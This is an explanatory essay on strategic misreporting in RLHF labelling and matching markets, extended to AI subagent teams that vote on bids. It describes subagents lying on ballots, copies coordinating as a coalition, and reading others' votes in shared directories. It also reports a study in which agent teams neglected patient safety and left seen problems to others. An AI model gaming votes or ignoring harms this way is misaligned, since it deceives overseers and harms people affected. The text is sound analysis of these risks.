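Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, study people who want different things but all dislike unsafe behaviour. If everyone prefers every safe course of action to every unsafe one, a single reward model fitted to unlimited data ranks them the same way. But its ranking also reflects the goals of whoever supplies most of the data. A group whose share of the data exceeds a certain threshold determines the entire ranking. In the worst case, with m options, that threshold is (m − 1)/m, which is two thirds for three options and 95 per cent for twenty.

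The sixty labellers who rank a first fall just short of the two-thirds threshold. The threshold is high because an opponent can put m − 1 points between two options that the large group ranks next to each other, which is also why one member of a team can outvote several others.

Lin and Brown tested this on simulated movement tasks in which the majority supplied ten times as much data as the others. The reward model still scored safe behaviour above unsafe, but it over-rewarded what the majority wanted. They propose learning several safe skills from the comparisons and combining them for a new task, instead of reusing the single reward.

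### Can a labeller gain by lying?

Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude from the theorem that labellers may have a reason to misreport. In the example, eleven of the sixty who rank a first could make a win by claiming to prefer c to b. Each lie takes one point from b, so b drops to 119 and a wins with 120. These labellers would still truthfully rank a first.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, examine methods designed for labellers with different preferences. These methods don't use the pooled Borda fit, because they keep each labeller's comparisons separate and estimate what each labeller values. One of them, Pessimistic Social Welfare, maximises the labellers' total reward using cautious estimates, and another, MaxMin-RLHF, maximises the reward of the worst-off labeller, but neither is strategy-proof.

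Suppose one labeller cares only about an answer's first feature, and a second labeller only about its second. Answer a has a value of 1/2 on both features, while b has 3/4 on the first and 0 on the second. If both labellers are honest, a is worth 1 in total and b is worth 3/4, so Pessimistic Social Welfare chooses a. If the first labeller pretends to dislike the second feature, a appears to be worth 0 to them and its total falls to 1/2, so b wins and the first labeller gets 3/4 instead of 1/2.

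A single liar can do far more damage than this. Suppose one option is excellent for every labeller but one. A second option gives that labeller a tiny benefit, is worth almost nothing to anyone else, and has a lot of some feature that nobody cares about. The labeller claims to care about that feature as much as the method allows, and the second option wins. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the resulting policy can be almost arbitrarily bad, even with unlimited data. The labeller uses the useless feature to exaggerate the gap between the two options, just as r used unattainable partners to exaggerate the gap between B and C.

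This result requires a method that lets labellers express how strongly they feel. In a pooled fit where everyone compares each pair once, a labeller who lies can give one of m options at most m − 2 extra points over an option they like less. One labeller among thousands can therefore gain only when the result is very close. A labeller who supplies much of the data, or a group that coordinates, has more influence.

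### What does a strategy-proof method cost?

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, a strategy-proof method with k labellers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total reward.

The proof turns an election into a training problem. Each voter becomes a labeller who values their first choice at 1, their second at almost 1, and everything else at almost 0. A strategy-proof training method would then give a strategy-proof voting rule, which by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem must follow one labeller or consider only two options. If it follows one labeller, it may pick that labeller's first choice, worth almost nothing to the rest, over an option that is the labeller's second choice and everyone else's first. Drawing a labeller at random doesn't help, because that can still rule out an option that is everyone's second choice.

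Their own method avoids this limit by assuming more about the problem. It works as follows:

1. Estimate how much each labeller values each feature, using only that labeller's comparisons.
2. Work out a range of plausible values around each estimate.
3. For each feature, take the median of the labellers' values.
4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within those ranges.

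The method needs rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and a policy that can set each feature independently. The best policy then sets each feature as high or as low as possible, depending on whether the median labeller likes it. In effect, the labellers take a majority vote between two options for each feature, so nobody can gain by lying.

The method would be fully strategy-proof if it had the exact reported values, but it has to estimate them, which leaves a small incentive to lie. With d features and n comparisons from each labeller, a labeller can gain at most about κ√(d/n) by lying, ignoring constants and logarithms. The factor κ is larger when the labeller's comparisons give less information about some of the possible policies. Collecting four times as many comparisons halves this bound.

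With k labellers, the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most about √(d/k) + c·k√(d/n), where c depends on how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The first term comes from using the median instead of the average, and shrinks with more labellers. The second comes from estimation errors and grows with the number of labellers, so it disappears only if n grows faster than k². Even if all labellers agree, the second term is k times as large as for one labeller.

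The median can also stay far from the average no matter how many labellers there are. If a tenth of them care deeply about a feature and the others don't care at all, the median is zero. The first bound therefore makes sense only when values are spread fairly evenly around their average.

This method wouldn't solve team T's problem, because T has to take one partner as a whole and can't choose the level of each quality separately.

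### A team that votes during training

Suppose developers train an agent on comparisons of the four partners by p, q and r, and the agent then submits T's list to the clearinghouse. If each member compares every pair once and answers honestly, the scores give the list A, C, B, D, and T gets C because A is unattainable. If r instead claims to prefer B to A and D to C, A and B have six wins each, C has five and D has one. The agent then ranks A and B first and second in some order, and T gets B. The agent is in effect a Borda team whose members voted before it submitted the list.

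When teams propose, this agent has no reason to misreport the ranking it has learned. A test of whether it reports that ranking truthfully would not detect r's lie, which happened during training.

The comparison with a Borda team isn't exact, partly because labellers compare pairs instead of submitting a ranking. Their answers can be inconsistent, which can help a labeller who misreports. Suppose three honest labellers rank four partners in the orders LMJN, MNJL and NLJM. J has 3 points and the others have 5 each. A fourth labeller who wants J can raise it to 6 by ranking it first, but whichever partner is ranked second gets 2 points and finishes with 7. In separate comparisons, the labeller can say that J beats all three rivals, and also that L beats M, M beats N and N beats L. Each rival then gets only one point, all four tie at 6, and J wins if ties are broken alphabetically.

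Inconsistent answers also make it easier for a coalition in a proposing team to work out how to lie. Each comparison between two rivals gives one point to one of them, so the liars only have to divide these points without letting any rival pass the target. This is a network-flow problem, which computers can solve quickly, whereas the same task with complete rankings is NP-complete. But labellers can lie only about the pairs they see, and whoever chooses the pairs can change the result without anyone lying.

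Labellers usually see neither the market nor each other's answers. A labeller who doesn't know the menu or the other votes can't lie safely, so r would be taking a risk by lying. But some labellers may know roughly what the others think, and the networks that Holliday and colleagues trained could exploit the Borda rule when given only the winner of each majority vote.

Another difference is that elections have a fixed set of candidates, while a language model can produce a vast range of answers and changes as developers collect more data. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) repeats this objection from Dai and Fleisig. It matters less for an agent that ranks a short list of partners, unless the agent has to judge partners its labellers never compared.

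Finally, developers may use one fitted model for many decisions. The lie that gets r a better partner in this market ties A and B, so in a later market where both are attainable, T might get B although r prefers A. A labeller who wants to promote the same option everywhere faces less of this risk. A team that votes again in each market can correct its list, but the false comparisons keep affecting a trained agent until its developers remove them and refit the model.

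## Where does the comparison with AI subagents hold, and where does it fail?

The comparison holds exactly for a system whose AI subagents rank the same options by different goals, vote once by the Borda rule, and send the resulting list to a clearinghouse that runs deferred acceptance. The proofs use only rankings, points and matches, so they apply to programs as well as to students. Suppose a company uses such a system to buy computing capacity. Four providers, A, B, C and D, can each take one more customer, and four companies want one provider each. Subagent p ranks the providers by cost, q by reliability and r by speed. If their rankings and the rest of the market are the same as in team T's case, r can get the company matched with B instead of C by casting the same false ballot.

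Few real systems will fit this description exactly. Some differences make misreporting for gain more likely, and others make it less likely.

### Does a subagent have anything to gain?

Students bring their own preferences to a team, but developers decide what to reward a subagent for. If they reward r for the speed of the company's provider, r gains from the lie just as a student would. A shared reward based on the provider's total points on honest ballots removes this incentive in a proposing team, but not in a receiving one.

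Other shared rewards can still give subagents a reason to exaggerate. If the developers reward all three for the company's profit, the subagents have one goal but may disagree about which provider serves it best. r may have test results that p and q haven't seen, and conclude from them that B will bring in more profit than C. It can then get B with the same false ballot as before. If r is right, everyone benefits. But r would do the same if its tests were faulty, and p and q could exaggerate based on their own evidence. Subagents with a shared reward should therefore show each other their evidence before they vote.

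The model also assumes that each member has a true ranking before it votes. A subagent may have no settled preference apart from the ranking that training makes it report. Suppose developers train r in many markets and reinforce the ballots that led to fast providers. Then r may learn to report B, A, D, C in a market like T's. If it has no other ranking, it isn't lying in the ordinary sense, but T still gets B.

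The theorems still apply if we treat r's reward as its true ranking. But r is harder to catch, because nobody can ask for its real opinion and compare the answer with its ballot. Developers would have to compare the ballot with each provider's measured speed instead.

### Copies that think alike

People who want to manipulate a vote together have to find each other and agree on a plan, but copies of one model with the same instructions and information may cast the same ballot without communicating. If every member of a proposing team is such a copy, their preferences don't conflict, and voting honestly gets them the option on the menu that they all like best. The risk arises when copies make up only part of a team, because they can then act as a coalition against the other members.

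Thinking alike can also backfire. In the version of w1 whose members all rank the applicants m1, m3, m2, a single member could get the team its first choice by reporting m2, m1, m3. If three copies all work out this ballot and cast it, the team list puts m2 first. When m1 proposes, w1 turns m1 down and keeps m2, whom all three copies like least. They would have done better to consider that the others would reason the same way, and to all report m1, m2, m3, which gets them m1.

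Some coalitions succeed only if their members submit different ballots. In the team choosing among J, L, M and N, the two manipulators could get J only if one reported J, M, L, N and the other reported J, L, N, M. If two copies of an agent each pick one of these ballots at random, they will get J half the time. Otherwise they will get M or L, their third and last choices, when honest votes would have given them their second. Giving each copy a serial number would solve the problem, because both could follow the rule that the copy with the lower number submits the alphabetically first ballot.

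Whoever decides how many copies to run can change the result without any copy lying. A second honest copy of r ties B and C at 7 points, and T gets B on the tie-break. Berker and colleagues defined manipulation leverage with such choices in mind, including a shareholder's choice between voting dishonestly and buying more shares. An AI system's operator can add copies of a subagent for the price of the computing time. With twenty providers, eighteen extra honest copies are always enough to do as well as one copy's best lie, and an audit for false ballots would find nothing. The company could prevent this by giving each role one ballot, however many copies fill it.

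### Who can see the votes?

Schmerler and colleagues imagined a student who needed unauthorized access to other people's rankings, but a subagent may have that access by design. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) ran teams of nine agents that each had a separate conversation with the model but shared one working directory. If subagents save their ballots in such a directory one after another, the last to vote can read all the others, and knowing the votes would be enough for r.

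Records of earlier matches also reveal part of the menu. If T submitted A, C, B, D yesterday and got C, then T could have had C but not A. The match doesn't show whether T could have had B or D, which T ranked lower. If the market hasn't changed, r can try its lie today at no risk, because T will still get C if B turns out to be unattainable. In a system that buys capacity every hour, r has many chances to experiment, whereas a student team chooses its professor once.

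The records may also be misleading. Berker and colleagues point out that strategic voters may choose what others learn about their votes, to avoid being exploited. For example, p could save a draft ranking in the shared directory and then submit a different one.

Shared records therefore make gaming more likely overall, but this is one of the easier problems to fix, because the system can collect all the ballots before it shows any. That wouldn't stop r in T's case if r had already learned the menu from past matches.

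### A team that wants two partners

Every protection for a proposing team assumes that it wants only one partner. Roth (1985), in *The College Admissions Problem Is Not Equivalent to the Marriage Problem*, proved that no procedure that always produces a stable matching can make honesty a dominant strategy for participants with several places to fill. This corrected a common belief that the results for one place carried over to several. Roth, and Dubins and Freedman, had earlier written as if this were true.

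Roth's example has three colleges and four students. College c1 has two places and the others have one each. Both c1 and c2 rank the students in numerical order, from s1 down to s4. College c3 puts s3 first and otherwise keeps the same order. The students rank the colleges as follows:

| Choice | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | c3 | c2 | c1 | c1 |
| Second | c1 | c1 | c3 | c2 |
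| Third | c2 | c3 | c2 | c3 |

Suppose the colleges propose and are all honest. In the first round c1 asks s1 and s2, c2 also asks s1, and c3 asks s3. Student s1 prefers c1 and turns c2 away. A chain of rejections follows:

1. c2 asks s2, who drops c1.
2. c1 asks s3, who drops c3.
3. c3 asks s1, who drops c1.
4. c1 asks s4, who has no other offer.

College c1 ends up with s3 and s4, its third and fourth choices. If it had put s2 and s4 at the top of its list, every student would have received exactly one offer, and c1 would have got its second and fourth choices in the first round. Its offer to s1 was a mistake because it led c2 to make an offer to s2, and c1 lost both s2, which it already had, and s1. A proposer with one place can't make this mistake, since it never has two offers out at once.

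Roth assumes only that a college is better off when it replaces one of its students with someone it ranks higher. The proof has to cover every stable procedure, so it has college c1 lie by naming s2 and s4 as its only acceptable students. The true lists and the false lists each allow only one stable matching, which any stable procedure must choose.

David Gale and Marilda Sotomayor suggested treating a college with two places as two colleges with one place each. Roth explains that this gives the right stable matchings but hides the college's incentives. When c1 lies, one of its places gets s2 instead of s3, and the other keeps s4. Dubins and Freedman's theorem allows this, since only one of the two "colleges" gains. A separate college might not lie just to help another, but a college with both places benefits when one gets a better student and the other keeps the same one.

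A company that bids for two providers is like c1 in Roth's example. It may gain as a whole by submitting a false list, so even subagents with a shared reward can have a reason to misreport. This makes gaming more likely, though the whole team may approve of it. The false list needn't hurt competitors: c2 and c3 there both move from their second choices to their first, while three of the four students get worse matches.

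### Prices and bundles

When bids include a price, as they often do, a company cares about the terms as well as the provider. *MarketDesign Survey* describes Hatfield and Milgrom's 2005 model, in which participants rank contracts instead of partners. If each of the four providers could sell at five prices, T's members would rank twenty contracts.

The proposing side keeps its guarantee as long as everyone signs at most one contract, but prices make misreporting inside the team easier. One ballot can now separate two contracts by nineteen points, up from three. A member can safely widen the gap by ranking contracts at prices no provider would accept between the two, since T can't get those contracts. In the worst case, one lie now has the same effect as eighteen extra honest votes, up from two.

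A ranking of single providers can't express a need for a bundle, as when a company wants storage from A only if it also gets computing from B. The subagents could rank all six pairs of providers, but the clearinghouse would then need a procedure that matches companies with pairs. *MenuNet* (Sun and Yokoo, 2026) lists such needs among the constraints under which a stable matching may not exist. When none exists, the theorems about stable procedures don't predict who can gain.

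### Matching rules that a network has learned

A clearinghouse might also replace deferred acceptance with a neural network. Ravindranath, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning for Two-Sided Matching*, were the first to train one for markets where both sides have preferences. Their network takes everyone's rankings as input and gives each possible pair a probability of being matched. Training penalises instability and regret, which is how much a participant could raise its chance of getting one of its top choices by submitting a false list.

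The experiments used four workers and four firms, a market small enough to try every false list. When only regret counted, the network left almost nothing to gain from lying, but its matchings were far from stable. When stability counted most, it came close to deferred acceptance. Between these extremes, some networks left much less to gain from lying than deferred acceptance does, with little loss of stability, provided the participants' preferences weren't too similar.

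Such a rule could reduce gaming by receivers, who can gain by misreporting under deferred acceptance. But proposers may lose their exact guarantee, because the penalty is an average over both sides and many random markets. That average can be low even if misreporting brings a large gain in one particular market.

A learned rule would also make it harder for a member to work out how to manipulate the vote. Under deferred acceptance, r only has to get B above C and can put A and D anywhere. Under a learned rule, every position on the team list may affect the probabilities, so r can't assume that any change is harmless.

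Later work has made learned rules strategy-proof by design. Maruo, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Learning Neural Strategy-Proof Matching Mechanism from Examples*, start from serial dictatorship, in which participants choose in turn, so no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the network learns from past matchings. Sun and Yokoo use menus. For each student, their network uses everyone else's reports to set the probability that each school will be available, then assigns the first available school on the student's list.

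The proof compares two neighbouring schools on a student's list. Suppose they are available with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the student values them at v₁ and v₂, and α is the probability that no school higher on the list is available. Listing the first school above the second, instead of the other way round, changes the student's expected value by

α · p₁ · p₂ · (v₁ − v₂).

This is never negative if the student likes the first school at least as much. Such swaps can turn any false list into the true one, so no false list does better. To guarantee this, Sun and Yokoo give up full stability. They train the network to spread the remaining unfairness evenly, and they tested it with up to 2,000 students and ten schools.

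This design would protect T's list but wouldn't stop r from lying. r's lie turns the team list into r's true ranking, and by Sun and Yokoo's theorem, no other list could be better for r, whatever the probabilities are.

### Preferences learned from past matches

A new subagent may not know which provider is fastest until the company has used several. *Optimal Analysis for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets with Serial Dictatorship* (2025) gives the similar example of employers in online labour markets, who learn how good workers are by hiring them. It traces this line of research to a 2005 paper by Das and Kamenica.

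Liu, Mania and Jordan (2019), in *Competing Bandits in Matching Markets*, studied proposers who submit a new ranking in every round. The clearinghouse runs deferred acceptance, and each proposer then gets a random reward from its partner. Proposers rank partners by their average reward so far plus a bonus, which is larger for partners they have rarely had. Under this rule, a proposer's total loss, compared with always having its worst stable partner, grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

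Because of the bonus, an honest learner sometimes ranks B above C even though C has done better so far. Nobody could therefore tell from a single ballot whether r was exaggerating or wanted to learn more about B. The second explanation would become less plausible after many rounds with B, because the bonus shrinks.

Liu and colleagues also find that a proposer who departs from the method while everyone else follows it can get someone better than its best stable partner in only about log n of n rounds. The proposer therefore has little to gain if the market has a single stable matching. If there are several, they leave open whether it can do much better than its worst stable partner.

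The protection is weaker without a clearinghouse. *Bandit Learning in Decentralized Matching Markets* (2020) describes a market with three participants on each side in which one participant can do better than it would with its stable partner, by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. *Improved Bandits in Many-to-one Matching Markets with Incentive Compatibility* (2024) offers a method with an incentive guarantee for markets where receivers take several partners.

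In the most recent of these models, from *Two-Sided Time-Independent Regret for Matching Markets with Limited Interviews* (Mirfakhar, Wang and colleagues, 2026), both sides learn, and applicants interview with a few firms before each round. With a clearinghouse, two interviews per applicant are enough to keep the total loss below a fixed limit, however long the market runs. In the version without a clearinghouse, a firm may be able to steer the market to a better stable matching by turning applicants away, but only if more than one stable matching exists.

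Interviews also make tanking possible, which means making a bad impression on purpose. Bailey proves that if a receiver tanks its interviews with everyone it ranks below a chosen stable partner, the effect on the stable matchings is the same as if it had truncated its list just after that partner. A receiving team that has to submit a complete list could therefore regain much of the power of truncation by tanking.

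Another of Bailey's theorems shows that proposers can't gain by making themselves look worse, but this guarantee again applies to the team and not to its members. Suppose a second company also wants C. If r makes T look like a troublesome customer, C may choose the other company, and T then moves on to B even though every ballot was honest.

Learning thus makes it harder for a manipulator to know which lie will pay, but easier to hide one.

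### What has gone wrong in AI teams

The failures that Srinivasan and colleagues studied had little to do with gaming. They gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers. All nine ran the same Claude model and had the same goals. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. This was impossible, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and treating even 27 of them cost $108,000, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

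Teams usually sacrificed more safety than single agents did. Teams of Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent did. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point. In a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A model's results on one job therefore poorly predicted how its teams would do on another.

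The researchers had a language model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients, or tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview did all three less often than a single agent, even though each team had nine agents. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. Agents kept to their own part of the job, and some that saw a problem ignored it, explained it away, or left it to others.

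Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on safety. When the analysis controlled for the three behaviours, the gap fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The explanation is weaker for the news job, where the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model. A regression can't prove what caused the gap, but an experiment supports that explanation. Teams did better when one agent was responsible for safety and could change any file, and most reliably when the manager also wrote down the safety requirements. Extra reviewers and a group chat didn't reliably help.

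These teams held no votes, and no agent had a goal of its own that it could have advanced by lying. The matching model would have predicted no gaming, but it would not have revealed the danger. The same thing could happen to a team that votes honestly. For example, p, q and r might each rank the providers by their own criterion and never check whether C stores customers' data safely, and the company would then get a harmful contract.

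The remedies for the two problems can conflict. Secret ballots make gaming the vote harder, but a safety lead has to see what the others are doing. A system could keep the ballots secret until everyone has voted and then show them to the lead. But a lead who can strike providers off the list could also remove C to get B, so developers shouldn't reward the lead for speed, cost or reliability.

### Is the model a good guide?

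The best argument for the model is that it gives exact answers about a particular design. A developer can check every ballot a subagent might cast instead of assuming that a strategy-proof clearinghouse keeps subagents honest. Some of the precautions the model suggests also take little effort.

The first objection to the comparison is that few AI systems resemble the model. Lark votes but doesn't enter a matching market, and the language models tested by Hoshino and colleagues entered matching markets without voting first. The model also can't predict how often subagents will lie. Developers who focus on gaming may overlook more ordinary failures, like those in the sepsis teams.

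The model's usefulness depends mainly on how the subagents are rewarded. If developers train subagents on separate rewards and let them vote on a bid, they should check before deployment whether a subagent can raise its own reward by misreporting, because training encourages each one to find ways to do so. If the subagents share a reward and the company wants one provider, it makes more sense to check first whether any of them is responsible for the final bid.
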